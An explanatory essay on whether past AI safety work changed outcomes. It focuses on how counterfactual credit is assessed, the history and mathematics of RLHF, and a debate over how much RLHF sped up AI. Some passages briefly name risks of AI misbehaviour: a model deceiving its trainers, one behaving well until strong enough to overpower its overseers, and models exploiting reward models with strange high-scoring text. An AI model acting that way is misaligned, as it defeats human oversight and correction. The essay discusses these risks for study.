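# Which past AI safety work changed outcomes? Retrospective assessments

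## What does it take to show that past safety work changed an outcome?

Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers, funders and organisations has worked to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. This AI safety community includes independent institutes, charitable funders and teams inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. By 2025, roughly a thousand people did this work full time. People who argue that the community made a difference most often cite six kinds of contribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. Safety frameworks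 are published policies in which a developer ties safeguards or pauses to what its models can do. The fifth kind is government policy, such as US export controls on advanced chips and laws whose duties begin above a set amount of training computation. The sixth is field-building, or drawing people, money and attention to the problem.

Whether past safety work changed an outcome depends on what would have happened if the people who did it had not. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Compared with it, a contribution can have four effects, often several at once: it can create something that would never have existed, make something happen earlier or later, change its form, or do harm.

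Work that would otherwise never have existed is rare and hard to identify. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion that John Wentworth opened on the forum LessWrong in 2024, collected candidates from the history of science. One candidate, logical induction, came from the safety community. It is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. After going through the earlier work, one participant judged that nobody else had been close to discovering it. That may well be right, but originality alone does not get a result into use, and logical induction has no evident place in how developers train or test their models.

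A contribution far more often changes when a discovery is made than whether it is made. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated an intellectual discovery as making information available earlier. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the book's last chapter, explains that an earlier answer is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but a great deal for a problem with a deadline, such as making a powerful AI system safe.

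A contribution can also change the form an advance takes without changing when it happens. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results within about a year of each other, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) observe in *Is Science Inevitable?* that Church's framework could have dominated and science would still have advanced. Similarly, a government that is going to regulate AI anyway might base its rule on computing power, revenue or number of users, depending on whose draft is available.

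The harm that most troubles the AI safety community's own members is acceleration, which means making more capable AI arrive sooner. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018, discusses this in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field. He argues that the community planned to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) faster than capabilities, but mostly helped capabilities advance faster than alignment. This harm need not cancel the work's other effects, because the same method can make each model safer and also hasten the arrival of stronger ones.

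### From a paper to an outcome

Suppose a research group writes a test of whether a model can break into computer systems. The test is an output. If a developer runs it on its models, that is uptake. If the developer then delays a release or adds a safeguard because of the result, that is a decision change, meaning a different choice about training, release, deployment or policy. The outcome is the resulting effect on the world, such as preventing break-ins.

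The evidence gets weaker at each step from research to outcome. Papers are easy to count. Adoption by developers is partly public, since they publish accounts of how they train and test their models, though they choose what to include. Decisions are harder to trace because companies make them in meetings and for several reasons at once. An outsider who learns that a company delayed a release after a safety test still does not know whether it would have delayed without the test. Outcomes are the hardest to establish, because a break-in that never took place leaves no record, and an attacker blocked by one company's model might have used another's.

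These doubts also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.8 chance that the developer would have run no comparable test otherwise, a 0.3 chance that the result then changed a decision, and a 0.3 chance that the changed decision altered an outcome. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Strong evidence of uptake can therefore leave real doubt about impact.

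### Would someone else have done it?

The broadest evidence on this comes from the history of science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and took them to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators focus on the problem.

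Merton also held that discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts from his work that many of Henry Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after his death and that other scientists made them again. On Merton's view, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises it, a lone discovery is one that others would have made later, so if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. It is hard to prove Merton wrong from the historical record, because rivals drop a problem once the answer is known. A participant in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* said that a true lone discovery is hard to verify unless the world neglected it for years, as happened with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, and that a neglected discovery has little effect in the meantime.

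Li and colleagues tested Merton's idea on citation data from some 40 million journal articles. They selected 12,564 heavily cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited source, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and ignored the old one, and then counted how often several papers displaced the same source. This was common, and large clusters turned up more often than Merton's statistical model predicts. The same pattern appeared in his 264 historical cases. However, two papers that displace the same source may not contain the same discovery, so the measure may overcount shared discoveries, and the sample includes only work that turned out to be important.

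Lists of famous independent discoveries cannot show how common they are, because people compile the lists by looking for such cases. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives fuller counts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies roughly 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein model in a shared data bank before publication, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. If an abandoned idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year of someone else publishing it, the chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). If the annual chance is 10%, which Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, the chance that nobody publishes it drops to 12%.

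He concludes that if people can see in advance that an idea is important, someone else would usually have found it anyway, and that the ideas at risk of being missed are those that look important only in retrospect. In structural biology, the most sought-after group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

The likelihood that someone else would have made the same advance varies across AI safety work. Many people look for techniques that make a product sell, but few look for ways to test for a danger that no customer has yet met. Merton's condition about attention implies that if the safety community supplied most of the attention to a problem, others would have been unlikely to rediscover the work without that community. Inevitability arguments from physics or biology, where thousands of people were already working on the question, therefore do not automatically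 apply to AI safety.

### Following a single decision

General rates cannot show whether a particular piece of work changed an outcome. To study a single case, political scientists use process tracing, in which they set out rival explanations of an event and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. The method uses four kinds of test, which differ in how much they prove. An institute might claim, for example, that its memo led a developer to postpone a model.

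If the developer's announcement echoes the memo's vocabulary, that is a straw in the wind, which mildly supports the claim but is consistent with many other explanations. Whether the memo arrived before the decision is a hoop test. If it arrived afterwards, the claim is false, but a memo that arrived in time may still not have changed the decision. Minutes in which executives gave the memo as their reason would be a smoking gun. They would strongly support the claim, but their absence would not refute it. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Passing it here might require minutes showing that everyone favoured release until they read the memo, and that nobody had any other objection. BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance for programme evaluators, cautions that such evidence is rarely available in practice.

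These tests rely mostly on dated documents, which establish the order of events and preserve the reasons people gave before they knew how things would turn out. But people can still disagree about what a document shows. When Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk the company that became OpenAI, he wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that someone other than Google should do it first. Ngo quotes the email as an example of reasoning that went badly wrong. A commenter on his essay saw no mistake, only a man who had found a way to gain power. Neither disputes the wording, but they disagree about Altman's motive, and an email written to persuade a wealthy backer is weak evidence of motive.

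Another way to assess whether safety work changed an outcome is to compare developers or countries that had contact with the safety community with those that didn't. If they behaved differently, the contact may be the reason. The best historical comparisons come from war and political division. Clancy reports that after the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. In 1990 an American mathematician said he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

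AI has had no separation like that. There are few frontier developers, and they differ in many ways besides their contact with safety researchers. Staff also move between them, and they all read the same papers. If a company with no safety team copies a method from a safety researcher's paper, comparing companies with and without safety teams will show no difference in its use, even though they all got it from safety research.

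Insiders' testimony can reveal things that no document records. But insiders also have reputations, funding and old quarrels at stake, and their memories shift to fit what actually happened. Ngo's account is somewhat more credible because it goes against his own community and admits his own failures. However, he favours one branch of the field, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), and he says the field went wrong as it moved away from that branch. One commenter asked him what the balance between safety and capability progress would have been with no public attempt at alignment research at all, which even an honest insider can't answer from memory.

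### When several causes would each have been enough

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to measure the effect of safety work on an overdetermined outcome, meaning one where several causes were present and each would have produced it alone. Suppose a developer's safety team, its lawyers and its largest customer would each have blocked a risky release. If any one of them had been absent, the other two would still have stopped it, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. Adding up these individual effects gives zero, even though the model would have shipped if all three had been absent.

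Both calculations are correct, but they use different counterfactuals. Anyone who credits safety work with changing an outcome therefore has to say whether they are imagining history without one paper, one team, or the whole community.

The same logic applies to blame, where people can use overdetermination as an excuse. Ngo describes people "jumping down the slippery slope". They consider an outcome so inevitable that their own part in it hardly matters, and so become a major force behind it. He suggests they ask what policy they would recommend to the whole field. That question is a good corrective when people are only guessing that the outcome is inevitable, but it does not change the estimate when a rival really was months behind.

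### A worked example

Since so many cases come down to timing, it helps to do the arithmetic once. Suppose developers adopted a safety method in 2022. Without the work that produced it, they would have adopted an equivalent in 2024 with probability 0.7, or in 2026 with probability 0.3. The expected shift is

0.7 × 2 years + 0.3 × 4 years = 2.6 years.

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | When an equivalent would have come | Expected shift |
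|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2024 (0.7), 2026 (0.3) | 2.6 years |
| Rivals closer behind | 2024 (0.9), 2026 (0.1) | 2.2 years |
| Rivals further behind | 2024 (0.3), 2026 (0.7) | 3.4 years |
| Small chance of long neglect | 2024 (0.6), 2026 (0.3), 2042 (0.1) | 4.4 years |
| Remove one team, keep other safety teams | 2023 (0.8), 2024 (0.2) | 1.2 years |
| Remove the community, including the 2024 rivals | 2026 (1.0) | 4.0 years |

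Shifting the odds between 2024 and 2026 has a limited effect on the estimate, which has to stay between two and four years. A one-in-ten chance that everyone overlooks the idea until 2042 has a much larger effect, and it is also the possibility people know least about.

The base case also assumes that many people are working on the same problem. A 0.7 chance that equivalent work appears within two years is about 45% a year, more than four times the 10% Clancy uses for an important idea. At Clancy's rate, the expected wait would be ten years.

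The last two rows depend on who counts as a safety researcher. If the rivals who would have delivered the method in 2024 belonged to the safety community, or took up the problem because of it, then removing the community also removes them, and the shift grows to four years. On the other hand, the people who built the method might have built it in 2022 anyway, for commercial reasons. If the chance of that is 0.4, the community's contribution shrinks to 0.6 × 2.6, or about 1.6 years.

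There is no agreed boundary around what counts as safety work. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Participants in the online debate *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* disagreed about how much related work by outsiders should count. One objected that it would be odd to say animal welfare gets plenty of attention because a huge number of academics study animals. That participant still expected people outside the community to do safety work in future, and thought industry might do it even if universities never did. An estimate that counts only today's outsiders would leave those people out.

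An average difference of 2.6 years also doesn't show when the difference occurs. In the base case, a world without the contribution lacks the method throughout 2023, has a 0.3 probability of lacking it in 2025, and certainly has it from 2026. The contribution may therefore be decisive if a dangerous model appears in 2023, but if one appears in 2027, the early start helps only through what people learned or built in the meantime.

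That residue can be large. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagined a science in which the important discoveries must come in sequence, one a year. Making next year's discovery now would bring every later one forward by a year too, so the benefit of a modest head start would continue for as long as the sequence lasts. Similarly, a method that speeds up one generation of AI models may speed up all the generations that build on it, and leave less time to prepare for each.

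### Catastrophes that never came

Nobody can observe an averted catastrophe, so there is no direct evidence that safety work has prevented one, which is the outcome the community cares about most. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, suggested a proxy in a 2021 online Q&A, when asked which safety research had actually reduced existential risk. His proxy was which techniques the companies that already train the largest models would use today if a sudden, vast increase in their computing power advanced machine learning to a dangerous level.

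Christiano thought AI companies would want something like RLHF, with the best evaluations they could find, and that their familiarity with such methods would help. He expected a moderate benefit from existing ideas about how AI systems might help people judge other AI systems' work. He thought broad arguments about AI risk would probably make staff quicker to notice warning signs, such as a model that deceives its trainers, and to pause. He gave a modest chance that interpretability would reveal a serious problem in a trained model and lead the company to change course. He thought the make-up of alignment teams and company governance would probably matter a good deal too, but he found these harder to trace to safety research.

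With this proxy, an investigator examines the methods a developer has ready to use, instead of an outcome that can't be observed. A method may be ready because customers paid for it, so showing that safety work made the difference takes separate evidence. Christiano acknowledged that imagining the computing power in the hands of the largest developers favours work that changes practice there. He had also helped to invent the first technique on his list. He was unsure how far the question helped in setting priorities, because he expected most research to matter indirectly, by speeding up later research and giving people practice.

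## Would AI companies have adopted RLHF without safety researchers?

RLHF is the clearest case of AI companies adopting something the AI safety community worked on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that by mid-2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it to train their leading language models. But RLHF also makes a better product, so companies had their own reasons to develop it. How much safety researchers changed depends on how long companies would have taken to develop it without them.

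### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To fix this, developers usually first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. RLHF then adds three steps.

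First, people look at two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent scores out of ten.

Next, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a single number. The usual formula comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and it works like the Elo ratings of chess players: the gap between two scores predicts how often one response will beat the other. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

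loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the person preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. E means the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a gap in scores into a probability. If one response scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they preferred the other.

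Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model tries to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that it now gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. If training has made a response ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Developers need this because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what people actually compared. Without the penalty, a language model can find strange text that scores well and that nobody would want.

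### From TAMER to InstructGPT

The idea of learning a reward from people began outside AI safety. In the late 2000s Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, developed TAMER, in which a person watched a program attempt a simple task and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict those signals and acted to earn approval. Riad Akrour and colleagues later trained agents from rankings of their behaviour, using features that programmers had chosen by hand, in tasks with at most four moving parts.

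In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledged that they were following Akrour's basic approach. Their contribution was to scale it up. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the true score. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves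 in under an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gave two motives. One was to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to write down. The other was the worry, which the paper attributed to Bostrom and others, that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2. Five thousand comparisons were enough to train the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and labellers preferred its text to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a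 quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They called their results mixed and said the work mattered for both capability and safety. For safety, they saw it as a step towards schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this in the next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained their labellers closely, collected about 65,000 comparisons in large batches and used models in the style of GPT-3. People preferred summaries from a model trained on this feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. The researchers said they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns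 about misaligned AI.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and described it as part of a programme to align AI systems with human intentions.

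Two more assistants followed in 2022, one from Anthropic and one from DeepMind. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models about once a week with fresh human feedback. The training also improved the models' scores on almost all of the paper's language tests. In some conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke harmful responses and compared the responses for harmlessness (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). DeepMind trained its assistant, Sparrow, on people's choices between answers and their judgements of whether an answer had broken a written rule. Both companies presented this work as a way to make AI systems safer to talk to.

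### Reasons to expect it anyway

By 2019 researchers outside AI safety already had nearly all the parts of RLHF. The reward model's formula was decades old, and Stiennon and colleagues note that similar methods had long been used to rank search results from ratings and clicks. The penalty for drifting from the original model came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it on systems that composed music and held conversations. While Ziegler and colleagues were applying RLHF to GPT-2, Florian Böhm and colleagues were independently fitting a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries and training a summariser against it. Merton called such independent discoveries "multiples". But Böhm's group worked on a smaller scale, and a summariser is much narrower than a general assistant.

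There was also plenty of commercial demand. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and customers wanted it to do what they asked. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data when they deploy them. Google came close to RLHF with its own method. By early 2022, its chatbot LaMDA generated several replies, scored them with a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings, and returned the best one. Google only needed to train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies to have something like RLHF.

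Companies could also make a model follow instructions without learning from comparisons, by using instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. In 2021 Google published FLAN, which used existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, and a collaboration of outside researchers did something similar with T0. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on both datasets, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. The test favoured InstructGPT because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing, while public datasets contain many questions with short answers that a computer can mark.

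A company without RLHF could have paid people to write better examples for training. Ouyang and colleagues tested this too, and found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to a same-sized model trained only on written demonstrations about 73% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but OpenAI itself sold a model without the reinforcement learning stage, text-davinci-002, for much of 2022. A company can evidently run a business on supervised fine-tuning, at least until a rival offers something better.

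Later methods reached a similar result with less machinery. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, trains the language model through a loss built on the Bradley-Terry formula, with no need to learn a reward function first. The trick takes only a few lines of algebra. For the objective R above, the best possible model satisfies

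π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^( r(x, y)/β )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels and leaves

loss(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] ) ]

A developer can minimise this with ordinary supervised training, which is much less fiddly than reinforcement learning.

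DPO's derivation begins with RLHF's objective, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had already written down the formula for the model that maximizes that objective. DPO is therefore better evidence that the problem has a simple solution than that researchers would have found it by 2023 without RLHF as a starting point. *InstructionCP* describes a method related to DPO that only needs each response to be rated good or bad. Any company with a popular chatbot can collect such ratings by adding a thumbs-up button, so the data, at least, would have been easy to get.

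### Reasons to think safety researchers mattered

All four papers from 2017 to InstructGPT came out of a small, overlapping group, with Christiano as an author of every one.

| Paper | Authors who also worked on another of the four | Total authors |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Amodei | 6 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano | 8 |
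| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Lowe, Radford, Amodei, Christiano | 9 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ouyang, Wu, Christiano, Leike, Lowe | 20 |

The same people carried the method to other companies. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell worked on both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the GPT-2 paper, moved to DeepMind and became a senior author of the Sparrow work. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind were the only other large developers that had described a general assistant trained with RLHF. Because the three companies' work was not independent, counting it as three separate discoveries would greatly overstate how close the rest of the industry was.

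Overlapping authorship shows that few people did the work, but not why they did it. Alec Radford, for instance, is best known for building the GPT models. John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, and his team went on to build ChatGPT. He might well have tried something like RLHF on language models even if no safety colleagues had suggested it. But he also cared about alignment, and gave it as his reason for moving to Anthropic in 2024, so it is unclear whether a counterfactual without the safety community should include him.

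The strongest evidence of influence is that the group kept working on the method for the five years between the backflipping robot and ChatGPT. In 2019 the method produced a summariser that copied its source, which would have given a product team good grounds to drop it. People who wanted RLHF as a foundation for supervising much more capable systems had a reason to continue. Other researchers knew about learning from human feedback but mostly left it alone, because asking a person to score everything an agent does is far too expensive. Casper and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with a key role in drawing deep reinforcement learning researchers' attention to feedback. Merton thought that rediscovery depends on how many people are working on a problem, and before 2020 hardly anyone was working on human feedback for large language models.

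### How far did adoption move?

Suppose that the companies and their large language models had developed as they did, but that nobody with a safety motive had worked on RLHF. Some company would probably still have released a popular chatbot by about 2023, using supervised fine-tuning and filters. Users would have rated its answers, and competitors would have looked for ways to turn those ratings into better ones. The LaMDA design was one step away. On that basis, a reasonable guess is that a major assistant trained with RLHF or a close equivalent would have appeared in 2023 with probability 0.35, in 2024 with probability 0.4, in 2025 with probability 0.2, and in 2027 with probability 0.05. Measured from the actual date of 2022, the expected delay is

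0.35 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.0 years.

Someone more impressed by LaMDA and Böhm's work might assign a probability of 0.7 to 2023 and 0.3 to 2024, which gives an average delay of 1.3 years. Someone who thinks companies would have been content with supervised fine-tuning might choose 2024 (0.4), 2025 (0.4) and 2027 (0.2), which gives 3.0 years. So the safety community probably brought RLHF forward by between one and three years. Christiano, defending his work, has also said that someone would have done it eventually.

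The answer changes with what is removed from history:

| Removed | What arrives later | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RLHF researchers only | A major assistant trained with RLHF | Up to about a year |
| Everyone with a safety motive | A major assistant trained with RLHF | One to three years |
| Everyone with a safety motive | Any assistant that follows instructions fairly well | A few months at most |

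The first row is short because DeepMind's safety researchers had helped write the 2017 paper and could have continued without OpenAI. The last row is even shorter because FLAN, LaMDA and text-davinci-002 all worked without the final stage of RLHF.

These are judgements, and they depend most on what Google would have done. If internal records showed that Google was already planning to train LaMDA against its own rating model, the estimate should fall below a year. If they showed that its engineers had tried reinforcement learning on language models and given up because training was unstable, three years would look more likely than one.

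A later version of RLHF might also have used different feedback. OpenAI's team gave its labellers written instructions and screened them for how well they could spot harmful responses. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A product team starting from user data might instead have trained on thumbs-up clicks, or on how long people kept chatting. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a customer may want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

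## Did RLHF make AI safer, or mainly speed it up?

If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by one to three years, models behaved better sooner, but they also became easier to sell sooner, which attracted money for building stronger ones. Estimates of how much this accelerated AI development range from a few days to about four months. The safety benefit is harder to measure. RLHF clearly improved models' everyday behaviour, but it is weakest in the situations that worry the safety community most.

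### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a retrospective on his RLHF work at OpenAI. He had never expected RLHF to solve alignment. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people judge an AI system's actions and train it to take the ones they approved of. He also expected this to run into trouble when people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones, or when a system could behave well until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. The remedies that interested him, such as giving the judges AI assistance, all needed a way to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could start on the harder problems.

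Christiano thought that work on RLHF barely changed the pace of AI, for several reasons. Imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and companies had other ways to fix obvious faults. The more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" was that he ranked among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over 2017 to 2020, or a few days (0.3% of four years is just over four days).

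He also argued that holding RLHF back would have gained little time. He thought people would have underestimated what AI could do, and that once they found out, investment would have risen faster from its lower base and cancelled most of the delay. That seems too confident, because late investment cannot instantly produce the chip factories and trained engineers that an earlier start would have.

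Christiano counted an improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment only if it addressed an important failure. His examples included rare but disastrous failures, answers that people can't check, and cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. Using RLHF to make a chatbot friendlier doesn't address any of these problems.

A commenter argued to Christiano that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. He replied that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner or in a different way, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. This is a fair answer, but a head start for safety research also gives products a head start. His defence is therefore stronger for the period before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was selling language models and researchers could learn from RLHF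 without bringing in much revenue.

### What was ChatGPT worth?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

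Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily use, released when few people had noticed how far models had improved since GPT-3. He expected supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so he preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If the extra $10 billion a year would have started four months later anyway, for example, ChatGPT added only about $3.3 billion.

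Habryka defended his $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could swing by about half from year to year, and that product success explained half of that swing, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His figure was 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano had objected that if every important event got so much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation, but he later conceded that independent effects don't add up that way. A hundred unrelated events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

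Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion, which is 2% of $500 billion or 5% of $200 billion. He guessed that a rise of that size would take one to two weeks off the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If the rise lasted only a year, he guessed less than a week.

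A simple model gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, a permanent 2% increase puts spending log₂(1.02) = 0.029 years ahead of schedule, or about 1.5 weeks. A 5% increase puts it 3.7 weeks ahead. Progress also depends on things that more money can't speed up, so the effect on when AGI arrives should be smaller.

Habryka replied that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI money, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. He was very unsure of this multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by it gives three to ten weeks.

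| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Christiano: investment 2–5% higher for one year | Under 1 week |
| Christiano: total investment 2–5% higher | 1–2 weeks |
| The same rise with Habryka's multiplier | 3–10 weeks |
| Christiano: all effects of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka: the extra investment, plus a small chance of a much fiercer race | 8–16 weeks |

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes RLHF's share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would have credited it with much less. Both were still arguing about weeks, and they disagreed as much over the size of RLHF's share as over the multiplier.

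Habryka worried even more about the number of companies in the race. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the leading labs at the time, and harder to regulate. Another commenter expected large companies to be easier to regulate, because they often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. Both effects are hard to include in an estimate of acceleration in weeks.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, made a broader version of Habryka's complaint, arguing that practical alignment work speeds up AI by appealing to investors and making AI far more acceptable to governments. He admired the honesty of Christiano's retrospective but thought it only partly addressed how much the work would hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen's mechanism is plausible, but it applies to anything that makes AI more reliable. He also didn't estimate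 the size of the effect, so his argument doesn't refute Christiano's estimate of a few days.

Christiano thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models than against RLHF. Dario Amodei has since agreed with a colleague's account that OpenAI's early scaling work took place within the safety team he had started there. The team wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take safety seriously. The safety community's total effect on the pace of AI may therefore be much larger than the effect of RLHF.

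### Two tests of the critic's case

If RLHF made ChatGPT a success, similar models without it should be much worse. Two models OpenAI had sold allow roughly this comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One user disagreed because he had found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day, after unimpressive attempts at dialogue with text-davinci-002.

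The comparison has two flaws. OpenAI warned that its models might differ in their training data as well as their training method, so the improvement may not all come from RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had also already learned from human ratings, so a small gap between the two models would suggest that companies could do without the reinforcement learning step, but not without human judgements.

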